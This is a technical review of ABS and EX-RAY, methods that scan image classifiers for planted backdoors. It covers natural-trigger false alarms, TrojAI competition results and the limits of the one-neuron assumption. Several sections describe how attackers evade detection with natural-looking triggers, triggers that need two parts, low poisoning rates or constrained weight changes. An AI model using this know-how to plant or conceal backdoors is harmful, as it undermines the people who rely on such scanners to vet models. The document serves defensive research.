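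Liu and colleagues also suggest speeding up ABS by finding a quick way to discard uninteresting neurons. Dhonthi and colleagues tried grouping neurons with similar activations and stimulating only one representative of each group. For a small network without convolutional layers, this reduced the time from 301 seconds to 147, including the grouping. For all four convolutional networks, the grouping took more time than it saved, and one scan went from 174 seconds to 1,840.

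## False alarms from natural features and results on the TrojAI models

The clean CIFAR-10 models that reached a REASR of 80% in the ABS experiments probably did so because they associated antlers with deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so some models learn to treat antlers as almost conclusive evidence of a deer, and they classify even a frog as a deer when antlers are stamped on the image. The high-scoring patches that Liu and colleagues show from clean models look like antlers and make the models classify images as "deer".

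A feature like this passes every step of ABS. A neuron that responds to antlers raises one label's score much more than the others, so it ranks high among the candidates. Frogs, trucks and ships have no antlers, so a patch can probably excite this neuron without disturbing many others, and confounding doesn't rule it out. Antlers also fit within the usual size limit of 6% of the picture. Liu and colleagues suggest also checking whether the reconstructed patch already appears in clean pictures of the target label.

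In *Ex-Ray*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) call such a feature a natural trigger. In a clean ImageNet model they found a patch of 25 by 25 pixels, about 1% of the picture, that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. When they stamped it in the corner of hummingbird pictures, the model classified 78% of them as juncos. They argue that natural triggers are inevitable, because almost any model will classify a picture as a junco if a junco covers 80% of it, and the only question is how small the patch can be and still have that effect.

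An alarm about antlers points to a real weakness, but not a planted one. The distinction matters because a planted backdoor is a reason to discard or repair the model, and repair seems to work better on planted triggers. Liu, Shen and colleagues retrained five trojaned and five clean CIFAR-10 models on pictures stamped with the reconstructed patches so that the models would unlearn the link to the target label. After retraining, the average patch size needed to produce that label rose from 19 to 97 for the planted triggers, but only from 26 to 60 for the natural ones. Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage points in the trojaned models and 2.8 in the clean ones.

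### Thirty downloaded models

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public collection, the Caffe model zoo, without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Fifteen of the models sort faces into eight age groups, and the other fifteen classify them as male or female. ABS built its patches from one image per label, with the usual size limit, and the researchers then tested each patch on 1,000 randomly chosen images.

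One age model stood out with a REASR of 88.1% for a patch that sent faces to the 25–32 group. The other 14 scored between 11% and 57%, and chance can explain only a couple of points of the difference with 1,000 test images. One gender model reached 85.9% with "female" as the label, but the other gender models scored between 55% and 83%. A high score also means less when there are only two labels. If REASR includes faces that the model would have labelled female anyway, a patch that does nothing might score about 50%.

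The scan can't establish whether either score reflects a trojan or a false alarm, because nobody outside the original training process knows how these models were made. Someone would have to find the poisoned training images or the attacker's trigger to prove a trojan, or know that the training was clean to prove a false alarm. The suspicious age model had a test accuracy of 71.2%, close to the 75.3% average of the others. This fits either explanation, because a well-made trojan hardly changes accuracy. A harmless explanation might be that the model predicts a common age group when a patch disrupts the face. Liu and colleagues call the age model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", which seems about right.

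The 88% threshold in the released code would flag the age model by a tenth of a percentage point and pass the gender model. The age model's distance from its neighbours is much better evidence than that margin.

### Triggers aimed at one source class

Natural triggers cause more false alarms when the scanner also looks for label-specific backdoors, whose trigger works only on pictures of one source class. An ordinary ABS scan requires a patch to turn frogs, trucks and ships into deer, while a label-specific scan accepts one that turns only cats into deer. Such a patch is easier to find because cats and deer both have fur, four legs and a similar outline. The scan also has more chances to raise a false alarm, since ten labels form 90 pairs of source and target.

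Liu and colleagues tested this by putting ten triggers into one CIFAR-10 ResNet. Each trigger made the model label images of one class as the next class in the list, such as airplanes as cars. They poisoned 10% of the training images, and the real triggers worked 93.7% of the time on average. Since each trigger has no effect on other classes, one image per label was no longer enough, and they added five per label to test the patches.

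ABS found nine of the ten triggers, each with a REASR of 100%, and missed the one that turned horses into ships, which scored 17%. But "deer" also reached 100% in the clean models, again with a patch that looked like antlers. The next-highest clean score was 50%, for "dog", and the other eight labels scored 33% or below. The 100% for "deer" in the trojaned model is therefore poor evidence of a trojan, so only eight of the nine detected triggers distinguish that model from a clean one.

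With six images per class, a patch also has to work on only six similar pictures to reach 100%.

### The TrojAI competition

ABS faced this problem on a much larger scale in TrojAI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models, the task ABS was built for. In each round, the organisers trained a large collection of clean and trojaned models. Teams could practise on a labelled training set, but a government server scored their software on hidden test models.

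The first four TrojAI rounds used image classifiers. Most images showed artificial traffic signs, each a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle, pasted onto street scenes. The trigger was either a polygon on the sign or an Instagram-style filter, and a backdoor could be limited to one source class. The training set for round 2 had 552 clean and 552 trojaned models in 22 designs.

Liu adapted ABS for these rounds by adding the target label's logit to the patch search. For each possible source class, he used stimulation to pick the three most likely target labels, then tried to reconstruct a trigger for them. Scanning a model took 337 seconds and produced 8.5 triggers on average.

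Many of those triggers were natural features. In one clean model from round 2, two of the signs are blue octagons that differ only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch resembling the second sign's symbol that made the model classify the first sign as the second. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged the model as trojaned.

A strict size limit would not have solved this, because the real polygons in round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. With the limit at 3,200, ABS could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

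In round 3, the organisers used adversarial training, which also trains the model on images altered to fool it, to push the classes further apart. This reduced the number of natural triggers. In round 4, they provided only 2–5 clean images, down from 10–20. This made it easy to find a patch that happened to work on all of them, and the false alarm rate rose to its highest level.

### How EX-RAY compares two sets of features

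EX-RAY is an addition to ABS meant to remove these false alarms. It checks whether a reconstructed trigger contains only features that already distinguish the source class from the target class. Antlers distinguish deer from horses, so an antler patch that makes the model classify horses as deer is probably natural, but a yellow square with the same effect probably isn't.

Comparing pixels wouldn't work well, because antlers can appear anywhere in a picture. EX-RAY therefore compares the channels of an inner layer, usually the second-last convolutional one. It looks for a mask M that gives each channel a value between 0 and 1. If s and t are the layer's activations for a source picture and a target picture, the mask must meet two conditions:

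- M·s + (1 − M)·t makes the model answer with the source class
- (1 − M)·s + M·t makes the model answer with the target class

Swapping the marked channels between a horse and a deer must make the model classify each as the other. A mask value of 0.5 mixes the two activations equally. Swapping every channel always works if the model classifies both pictures correctly, so the search starts with a mask of ones. Gradient descent then minimizes the sum of the mask, with a heavy penalty whenever either of the two conditions fails.

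With several pictures per class, EX-RAY pairs them at random and looks for one mask that works for all the pairs. It does this twice. The first mask, M₁, separates clean source pictures from clean target pictures. The second, M₂, separates clean source pictures from the same pictures with the trigger added. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

where the minimum on the left is taken channel by channel and β is 0.8 by default.

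Suppose a layer has four channels, which respond to antlers, hooves, the shape of the head and the colour yellow. The mask between horses and deer might be (1, 0, 0.5, 0). If an antler patch has a mask of (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0), the overlap is 1.3. The smaller mask also adds up to 1.3, so the threshold is 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04. The overlap exceeds it, and the patch counts as natural. A yellow square with a mask of (0.2, 0, 0, 1) has an overlap of only 0.2, below the required 0.96, and counts as injected.

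Because the search is random and uses few pictures, two masks for the same natural difference can look different. EX-RAY therefore also tries each mask in the other's place. If both still swap the classes at least 80% of the time in both directions, it classifies the trigger as natural even though the masks overlap little. It classifies a model as clean when all its reconstructed triggers are natural.

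The two-way swap matters because a patch can turn a horse into a deer by hiding the mane as well as by adding antlers. A mask that only has to turn horses into deer may include the antlers and leave out the mane, so the patch looks foreign. On the round 2 models with polygon triggers, the two one-way versions were 82% and 83% accurate, compared with 88% for the full method. The full method's advantage was smaller on most of the other sets.

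### Fewer false alarms and more missed trojans

Liu, Shen and colleagues ran ABS with and without EX-RAY on the training sets of rounds 2 to 4 and on 24 ImageNet models:

| Models | Trojaned / clean | Trojans found by ABS | With EX-RAY | False alarms from ABS | With EX-RAY | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 276 / 552 | 254 | 198 | 218 | 19 | 71% → 88% |
| Round 2, filters | 276 / 552 | 260 | 204 | 293 | 32 | 63% → 87% |
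| Round 3, polygons | 252 / 504 | 235 | 200 | 208 | 46 | 70% → 87% |
| Round 3, filters | 252 / 504 | 213 | 149 | 334 | 39 | 53% → 81% |
| Round 4, polygons | 143 / 504 | 137 | 105 | 355 | 53 | 44% → 86% |
| Round 4, filters | 361 / 504 | 331 | 242 | 376 | 46 | 53% → 81% |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 / 17 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 71% → 100% |

The EX-RAY paper reports that the method removes 78–100% of false alarms, produces 0–30% more false negatives and raises accuracy by 17–41 percentage points. The 100% and the 0% come from the small ImageNet set. On the TrojAI models, EX-RAY removed 78–91% of the false alarms but lost 15–30% of the trojans that ABS had found. In the first row, the number of missed trojans more than tripled, from 22 to 78.

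The gain in accuracy is partly due to the mix of models. Every row but one has many more clean models than trojaned ones, so false alarms lower accuracy a lot. On the round 4 polygon set, labeling every model clean would be right 78% of the time, far more often than ABS alone. Liu, Shen and colleagues also chose generous size limits (900 to 1,600 pixels) so that ABS would miss few trojans, which left many false alarms for EX-RAY to remove. With a stricter limit, ABS would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more trojans.

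Simpler filters did less well on the round 2 polygon triggers. The best of those that compared only the most important neurons reached 85%, three points below EX-RAY. EX-RAY also reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarms on polygon triggers from 332 to 73, but the number of trojans found fell from 180 to 127.

The hidden test sets give a fairer evaluation because the teams couldn't tune their software on them. TrojAI ranks detectors by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of being trojaned has a loss of about 0.693, and the programme's target was half that, 0.3465. The table also shows the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one.

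| Round | Loss, ABS alone | Loss with EX-RAY | ROC-AUC, ABS alone | ROC-AUC with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.324 | 0.736 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.323 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.322 | 0.549 | 0.902 |

In round 2, the loss for ABS alone was hardly better than the loss from giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor, and in round 4 it was worse. ABS with EX-RAY met the target loss in all three rounds.

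The main competing method was K-Arm, from the same Purdue group. K-Arm switches between labels as it refines their patches. It mostly picks labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that it doesn't drop the right label too early. ABS with EX-RAY had the best overall result in rounds 2 and 4. In round 3, K-Arm came first and ABS with EX-RAY came second, with a loss 0.023 higher.

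EX-RAY also makes it practical to search for large triggers. Without it, a size limit generous enough to find them would flag nearly every model. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* tested EX-RAY on composite backdoors, in which the trigger is an ordinary object or person appearing alongside the image's usual subject. For example, one face recogniser identified George H. W. Bush as his son when Barbara Bush was also in the picture. Across five data sets, ABS alone classified 58–70% of the models correctly, and adding EX-RAY raised this to 83–88%.

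### When an injected trigger looks natural

EX-RAY can miss a trojan when its trigger resembles a natural difference between two classes. In one trojaned TrojAI model, the source and target signs differed mainly in border color, red or white, and the trigger was a red polygon. The masks for the trigger and the natural difference overlapped, so EX-RAY classified the model as clean.

The opposite error occurs when two classes are almost identical. One clean model had two very similar signs, and a few arbitrary pixels were enough to make it classify one as the other. These pixels didn't resemble either sign, so EX-RAY treated them as an injected trigger.

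An attacker who knows about EX-RAY can choose a natural-looking trigger on purpose. Liu, Shen and colleagues cut pieces out of a dog picture and used them as triggers for "dog", training ten trojaned CIFAR-10 models for each size:

| Trigger size in pixels | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger's success on clean models | 39% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| Trojaned models detected | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
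| Clean models flagged | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The largest piece covers about a fifth of the picture, and EX-RAY missed half the models that used it. Liu, Shen and colleagues reply that this is hardly a meaningful attack, since the same piece already fools clean models 70% of the time. That is a fair point about the largest piece, but EX-RAY also missed two of the ten models that used a smaller one. There the backdoor raises the success rate from 63% to nearly 100%, which would still be useful to an attacker.

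Some missed attacks of this kind are hard to avoid, because a filter that accepts antlers as natural can't easily flag a model that an attacker has trained to rely on antlers even more. Raising β would catch more of these attacks but bring back false alarms, so the right setting depends on whether missing a trojan is worse for the user than discarding a clean model.

Another attack trains the model so that images with the trigger produce internal activations similar to those of clean images of the target class. ABS with EX-RAY still detected the trojaned model, but at the strongest usable setting it also flagged 65% of the clean models. The attack lowered the trojaned model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

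### How the programme now judges trigger reconstruction

Reese and colleagues conclude that reconstructing triggers was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative was to look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. This is much faster and works best on small models when the scanner has other models for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a trojan become too faint to detect this way.

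This verdict covers a whole family of methods, of which neuron-based scanning is only one. Reese and colleagues say that neuron-based scanning detects backdoors in a more targeted way because it isolates the neurons responsible, but warn that it can take a lot of computation in models with many neurons. Searches that work directly on the input are quicker but can struggle with complex triggers. Methods such as FeatureRE, which constrain a whole layer's activations, can handle more complex triggers but may not generalize as well across model designs.

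The final report repeats EX-RAY's published gains in accuracy, but three of EX-RAY's developers co-wrote the report, so this is not an independent check. The report also treats natural triggers as more than false alarms, because models can learn exploitable shortcuts from their training data without any attacker, for example by associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues think the tools built to find trojans could help find and fix these flaws too.

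## The one-neuron assumption and backdoors spread over many neurons

ABS relies on the assumption that stimulating one neuron, rather than a group of interacting neurons, is enough to raise the target label's logit in a trojaned model. Liu and colleagues say this held for every trojaned model they studied.

ABS needs at least one neuron, in any of the layers it scans, that raises the target label clearly above the others on every clean image. This neuron must also rank among the top candidates, and some patch or filter must be able to activate it. The backdoor may use other neurons too, though these conditions become harder to meet as it spreads over more of them. Other researchers sometimes describe a stronger assumption. For example, *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) describes ABS as assuming a single backdoor neuron that on its own makes the model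 assign the target label to every validation image.

### Why one neuron might be enough

In a poisoned training set, two pictures of a frog may differ only in a yellow square, but one is labelled "frog" and the other "airplane". The frog's features can't account for the different labels, so training pushes the network to detect the square. This trigger is the same in every poisoned picture, so it is much easier to learn than airplane wings, which vary in shape, colour and angle. Liu and colleagues conclude that "one or a set of inner neurons" most likely represents the trigger.

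That conclusion is broader than the assumption, because a set of neurons can represent an easy feature without any one of them being sufficient.

*Poison as a Cure* (2019) analyses a small network that is close to the ideal case for ABS. One input carries the poison signal, and the others carry ordinary evidence about two classes. Of the three hidden neurons, only the third responds to the signal, and its weight is much larger than the others' because it must outweigh the ordinary evidence. If that evidence contributes −4 and the third neuron outputs 1, its weight must be more than 4. Stimulating this neuron would reveal the backdoor. But the analysis starts from a network with a dedicated neuron, so it doesn't show that training a large network would produce one.

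Larger models do show some concentration, such as the groups of trigger-only neurons that Gu and colleagues found. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, *UNIT* (2024) picked out the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that mattered most for poisoned pictures, and found that their activations differed greatly between 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned pictures. In a layer with 256 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, 1% would be about 164 of 16,384 neurons. The comparison doesn't test whether any one of them would be enough on its own.

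Liu and colleagues give a geometric argument for the ridge in their car example, which a sweep of α crosses whatever the value of β. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron in a layer. Images of frogs lie fairly close together, so the region that the model labels "frog" is local. Adding the trigger to any image has to move it into the region for the backdoor's target label. That region must therefore be within reach of every image, so Liu and colleagues expect it to cut across the whole space.

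This shows less than the image of a ridge suggests, because a trigger that works on every picture must move every picture into the target region, but not necessarily along a single neuron's axis. The region might lie where the sum of fifty activations is high, in which case sweeping one neuron would reach it only at an activation far higher than any picture can cause. Or it might lie where α and β are both high, in which case sweeping either one alone can miss it completely.

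### Several neurons that each suffice

Most backdoors in the ABS experiments involved more than one neuron. Among the ten candidates tested per model, Liu and colleagues found an average of 2.0 compromised neurons in the ImageNet models and 8.0 in the face recognisers. The averages for the seven main combinations of data and network ranged from 3.1 to 5.8.

These numbers don't contradict the assumption, because a patch built from any one of the neurons worked. Several neurons that each suffice make a backdoor easier to find by stimulation. A backdoor that needs several neurons together is harder to find, and switching neurons off gives almost the opposite picture:

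| How the backdoor uses its neurons | Raise one neuron on a clean picture | Switch one neuron off on a triggered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron is sufficient | The target label rises strongly | The backdoor still works |
| Two neurons are needed together | Nothing happens | The backdoor fails |
| Many neurons each add a little | The target label rises slightly | The backdoor is almost as strong |

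The counts can't show how common the last two arrangements are. A neuron counts as compromised only if the patch built from it works almost as well as the best one, so a neuron that leads to no working patch isn't counted. The count also can't go above ten, the number of candidates tested.

Some of the counted neurons may not have been enough to change the label on their own either. Suppose five neurons respond to a yellow square. A patch that excites one of them will probably be a yellow square, which will excite the other four too. REASR measures the patch's effect through the whole network, so all five could count as compromised even if the label depends on their combined effect. This helps ABS, because it needs only one neuron from which it can reconstruct the trigger.

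Liu and colleagues also tried building patches from all the compromised neurons of a model at once, by maximising the sum of their activations. For 15 Network in Network models with patch triggers, these patches looked no better than those built from one neuron, and both kinds had very high REASR. This reasonably supports using one neuron when one is enough. But the single-neuron scan had already found every neuron in the sum, so the trial doesn't test backdoors that such a scan misses.

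### Fifty small contributions

Suppose that a backdoor is spread over 50 neurons in the last hidden layer. The trigger raises each neuron by 2, and each has a weight of 0.5 towards "airplane", so together they raise the airplane logit by 50 × 2 × 0.5 = 50. Each neuron contributes only 1, so one neuron alone would have to rise by 100 to have the same effect.

Stimulation might still find one of these neurons, because its curve is a rising straight line and ABS sets no upper limit based on the activations that pictures cause. If the sampled range goes up by 100, ABS records an elevation of 50. But an ordinary neuron with a weight of 1 gets an elevation of 100 over the same range, and ten such neurons, each favouring a single label, would fill the shortlist. Limiting the range to realistic activations wouldn't help, because with a limit of 5 above the observed activation, each of the 50 neurons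 would show an elevation of only 2.5.

If one of them does reach the shortlist, the reconstruction is likely to fail. No picture can raise the neuron by 100. The true trigger raises it by 2, but it also moves the other 49 neurons by a total of 98, and f₂ penalises changes in the rest of the layer. The two activation terms change the cost by

98·w₁ − 2·w₂

where w₁ is the weight on the other neurons and w₂ the weight on the candidate. This is negative only if w₂ is more than 49 times w₁. With equal weights, the true trigger costs more than leaving the picture alone, so the search moves away from the right answer.

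With little or no weight on f₂, what the search finds depends on what else excites the candidate neuron. If the trigger is the neuron's strongest stimulus, the search may find it and activate the other 49 neurons as a side effect. If the trigger raises the neuron's activation by 2 and a patch of grass raises it by 6, the search will more likely produce grass. ABS can therefore sometimes find a backdoor spread over many neurons, but this takes some luck.

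### Two neurons needed at once

In a second invented example, the backdoor raises the target logit by min(a, b), the smaller of two neurons' activations. A ReLU network can compute this exactly, because for activations of zero or more

min(a, b) = relu(a) − relu(a − b)

Suppose that b is zero on clean pictures and that the trigger raises both neurons to 10:

| a | b | relu(a) | relu(a − b) | Rise in the target logit |
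|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

On a clean picture, the curve for a is flat however far ABS raises a's activation. The curve for b is also flat if a starts at zero. The stimulation step therefore identifies neither neuron as a candidate, even with a wider range or denser sampling, so ABS never starts its search for a trigger from them.

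A clean picture that activates b would partly reveal the backdoor. If b is 3 on a picture of a truck, the curve for a climbs to 3 and then levels off. But ABS ranks each neuron by its lowest elevation across the pictures, so a single picture with b at zero brings a's elevation back to zero.

The backdoor may be visible one layer later. That layer contains u = relu(a) and v = relu(a − b), and the target logit rises by u − v. Stimulating u while v stays at zero raises the target logit, so u is a good candidate. To confirm it, the search has to find a patch that raises u without raising v, which requires raising both a and b. The f₂ term hindered the search in the 50-neuron example, but it helps here because it penalises a patch that raises a alone, since that also raises v.

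So the assumption can fail in one layer and hold in the next. ABS may still find the backdoor if it scans a layer where one neuron is enough. But it may skip that layer because, according to Qiu and colleagues, it scans only selected layers to save time.

### A trigger with two required parts

Veldanda and Garg tested ABS on a backdoor of roughly this kind. Their CIFAR-10 model assigns the target label when a picture contains both a red square and a yellow triangle. The two shapes together worked on 99.9% of pictures, and according to *NNoculation* the model ignores either shape alone. Veldanda and Garg report that ABS fails on this model, but they don't give the REASR or say which neurons ABS selected.

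Without those details, we can't tell which step failed. A later layer might contain a neuron that responds only to the pair, such as relu(a + b − 15), where each shape contributes 10. Stimulating this neuron directly would raise the target label's score. But if the search starts from a picture with neither shape, adding part of the red square leaves the sum below 15 and the neuron at zero. Small changes to the patch then don't affect the neuron, so its gradient is zero and can't guide the search. The reconstruction would fail even though the one-neuron assumption holds.

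*FaceHack* (2020) reports that the two-part trigger made two neurons responsible for the backdoor. It also reports that its own triggers, which were natural facial characteristics, strongly activated several neurons in the second-to-last layer. This doesn't show that the backdoor needs all of them, since the compromised neurons in the ABS experiments were also mostly in groups.

ABS's threat model excludes combinations of triggers, so this failure doesn't contradict the published claims, but it does show that an attacker can easily build a backdoor they don't cover. The attack depends on the model requiring both shapes. Merely dividing a trigger into pieces made no difference in the ABS experiments, where one of the five patch triggers consisted of several separate pieces and REASR was still 100% for every network type. Presumably, those models weren't trained to ignore a single piece.

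*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) says that a spread trigger can easily bypass ABS. This is doubtful as a general rule, given the multi-piece result and the scores of 90% to 100% for faint patterns covering the whole picture. A few neurons can detect a trigger that is spread over many pixels. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) makes the more cautious claim that advanced attacks may hide the correlation between one neuron and the backdoor.

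Abbasi and colleagues likewise distinguish backdoors encoded across several layers from those that hijack neurons. Their examples of distributed backdoors include warped images, frequency patterns and style changes. These categories describe the design of the attack more than the neurons a particular model ends up using. In the comparison described earlier, ABS detected 11 of 20 models with warping triggers, so it can sometimes find backdoors that have diffuse triggers.

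### Features that don't line up with neurons

More generally, a feature may not have its own neuron, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. It can do this through superposition, in which each feature is a pattern of activation across many neurons. Each neuron then helps represent several unrelated features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, reports that studies have repeatedly found such neurons.

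Image models show signs of this too. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated sets of pictures to illustrate what 100 randomly chosen neurons respond to. An automated evaluation counted only 28% of the neurons as successes. This was a small pilot, and the neurons behind a backdoor could well be easier to interpret than most, because a trigger is an unusually reliable feature.

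Direct evidence about backdoors comes from vision transformers, a newer type of image model that splits a picture into squares and exchanges information between them. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, examined 33 trojaned models whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time. They ran each model on pictures with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in activations:

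r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without)

The result is a vector with one number per activation, which is a direction in activation space. Adding this vector to the activations of clean pictures made the model assign the target label to 93.7% of the pictures on average. Removing the direction from the model's weights reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The success rate fell below 5% for every attack except a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes.

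The geometric argument behind ABS is therefore partly right. A single direction can control a backdoor, but it needn't be the axis of one neuron. The models in this test have 768 numbers for each square of the picture. Like the direction in the example with 50 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 768 axes has only a small part of its length along each one, about 3.6%. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that features in transformers need not line up with single neurons, but they don't report how many neurons carry most of each direction. They also needed the trigger to find each direction.

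The choice of layer to scan also matters. When the trigger is fixed, the early layers of these models represent its parts at different places in the picture. That information then reaches the model's summary of the whole picture within two or three layers. A scan of an early layer might therefore find only fragments of a backdoor that is much easier to see in later layers.

### Models trained to hide from ABS

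Liu and colleagues tested the assumption on three kinds of CIFAR-10 models that an attacker had, in effect, trained with ABS in mind:

- in the first, activations within a layer differ from one another as little as possible
- in the second, the trigger changes activations as little as possible on average
- in the third, the largest change that the trigger causes is as small as possible

All three properties should make it harder for one neuron to stand out. Liu and colleagues trained models of each kind using the Network in Network, VGG and ResNet110 designs, and the real triggers still worked 100% of the time. For most of the models, accuracy on clean pictures fell as the property became stronger. The team stopped strengthening it once the loss of accuracy exceeded 3%, or in some cases when the quantity they were minimising was almost zero.

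ABS detected all of these models, but only after it tested the top 40 candidates instead of the usual ten. The compromised neurons must therefore have ranked below the top ten in at least some models. Liu and colleagues don't say how many models ABS would have detected with the usual ten, and they don't report individual REASR scores.

They also don't report how clean models score with 40 candidates, and every extra candidate is another chance of a false alarm. If each candidate in a clean model independently had a 2% chance of producing a patch that passes the test, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18% with ten candidates and 55% with 40. Reconstruction with 40 candidates would also take about four times as long, which for a ResNet110 means more than an hour instead of 1,000 seconds.

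These models may not spread their backdoors over many neurons. If a ReLU neuron's activation shrinks to a thousandth of its size and its outgoing weights grow a thousandfold, the model's output stays the same. A backdoor could therefore act through one neuron even though the trigger barely changes that neuron's activation. The results show that ABS can detect backdoors despite three particular attempts to hide them, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect backdoors that need many neurons. The lower detection rate in *A Tale of Evil Twins* suggests that a determined attacker can hide a backdoor better.

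### Failures at ordinary poisoning rates

More worryingly, ABS can miss backdoors even when the attacker makes no attempt to hide from it. Qiu and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with a small white patch as the trigger and poisoning rates of 50%, 11% and 1.5%. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time at every rate. ABS missed the backdoors at 11% and 1.5%, where the models' REASR scores were close to those of clean models.

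A scanner ought to work under these conditions. The trigger is a fixed patch covering 3.5% of the image, it works on every class, and the attacker poisons 11% of the training data, which is a lot. Qiu and colleagues note that real attacks often poison a few percent of the training data or less.

Their second test used a poisoning rate of 50%, at which they expected ABS to succeed, but kept each weight of the trojaned model within 0.01 of its value in a clean one. These were the highest REASR scores:

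| Data and model | Real trigger's success rate | REASR, clean model | REASR, trojaned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 99.84% | 0.212 | 0.218 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 99.82% | 0.577 | 0.560 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 99.78% | 0.086 | 0.096 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 99.91% | 0.327 | 0.312 |

Both trojaned VGG16 models even scored slightly lower than their clean counterparts.

Qiu and colleagues explain both results by the one-neuron assumption. They suggest that a high poisoning rate changes neurons so drastically that one or a few express the backdoor, while a lower rate spreads it across the network. For the second test, they say that the limit on weight changes means many neurons must contribute to the backdoor. Both explanations are inferences, because Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how many neurons carried the backdoor in any of these models. They call the first explanation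 only "one possible reason".

The limit on weights also leaves room for a large change in one neuron, because small changes to many weights can add up. A neuron in a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 windows and 256 input channels receives 2,304 inputs. In the extreme case where each input is 0.5 and every weight changes by 0.01 in the same direction, the neuron's total changes by about 11.5.

The misses at low poisoning rates may also occur because the compromised neuron ranks too low to be shortlisted. Suppose one neuron carries the backdoor at every rate, and a rise of 8 in the target logit is enough to change the answer. At 50% poisoning the neuron might raise the logit by 40, and at 1.5% by only 12. The trigger works in both models. But if ten ordinary neurons have scores of 15, the compromised neuron drops off the shortlist in the second model, even though it can still change the answer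 by itself.

### Why the two sets of results disagree

Liu and colleagues also used low poisoning rates, and they report scores of at least 93% for patch triggers on traffic signs and at least 90% on CIFAR-10. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rates | 1%, 9%, 50% | 1.5%, 11%, 50% |
| Networks | Network in Network, VGG, ResNet32, ResNet110 | VGG16, ResNet18 |
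| Patch triggers | Five, including yellow and red shapes, mostly about 6% of the picture | White square or triangle, 3.5% |
| Patch models at each rate | 35 | 4 |
| Test | Gap between trojaned and clean REASR | REASR above 88% |

The threshold can't explain the disagreement, because Qiu's trojaned models scored about the same as clean ones. The network and trigger can't explain it alone either, because they stayed the same within Qiu's experiment while the result changed with the poisoning rate. They may still matter in combination with the rate. For example, white is common in ordinary photographs, so a lightly poisoned model might detect a white square with neurons that also have other uses. ResNet18 is much wider than the other study's ResNets, so its backdoor could be spread over more neurons, but both studies include a wide VGG network.

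ABS sometimes works on ResNet18. In the comparison by Wang, Mei and their co-authors, it detected 18 of 20 ResNet18 models with patch triggers on CIFAR-10, although it had ten clean pictures per class.

The conflict may come partly from how Liu and colleagues reported their scores. They give a single REASR for all three poisoning rates without saying how they combined the scores. Qiu and colleagues suspect it is the best model's score, because only that reading matches their own results.

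It's unclear from the published numbers whether each group's score is an average. With ten pictures, each CIFAR-10 model's score is a multiple of 10%, so an average of three should often be 93% or 97%. Yet all 28 group scores for CIFAR-10, including those for filters, are 90% or 100%, which suggests that they aren't averages. But two groups of traffic-sign models have a score of 97%, which fits an average better than it fits any whole number of pictures out of 43.

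The wording of the ABS paper counts against Qiu's suspicion. Liu and colleagues say that almost all the trojaned models had very high scores, and that trojaned and clean models are clearly separated in a plot of all the scores. If the group scores were those of the best models, the published table would guarantee a score above the 88% threshold for only 62 of the 133 models with patches or perturbations, far fewer than the 127 to 132 estimated earlier from averages.

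Results for other defences don't show that low poisoning rates scatter a backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, includes a method that examines the weights and removes suspicious channels. The attack success rate became harder to lower with this method as the poisoning rate rose, which is surprising if heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few channels. Heavy poisoning might instead create more channels that can each trigger the backdoor on their own. This would help ABS, which needs to find only one of them, but a method that repairs the model would have to find them all.

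*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives how strong a trigger must be for a given poisoned share π of the training data. In its simplified model, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4) or π^(−1/2), depending on how much the trigger overlaps with a feature of the data. Lowering the share from 11% to 1.5% would therefore require a trigger about 1.6 to 2.7 times as strong. This shows that the poisoning rate affects what the model learns, but the derivation doesn't cover how many neurons carry the backdoor.

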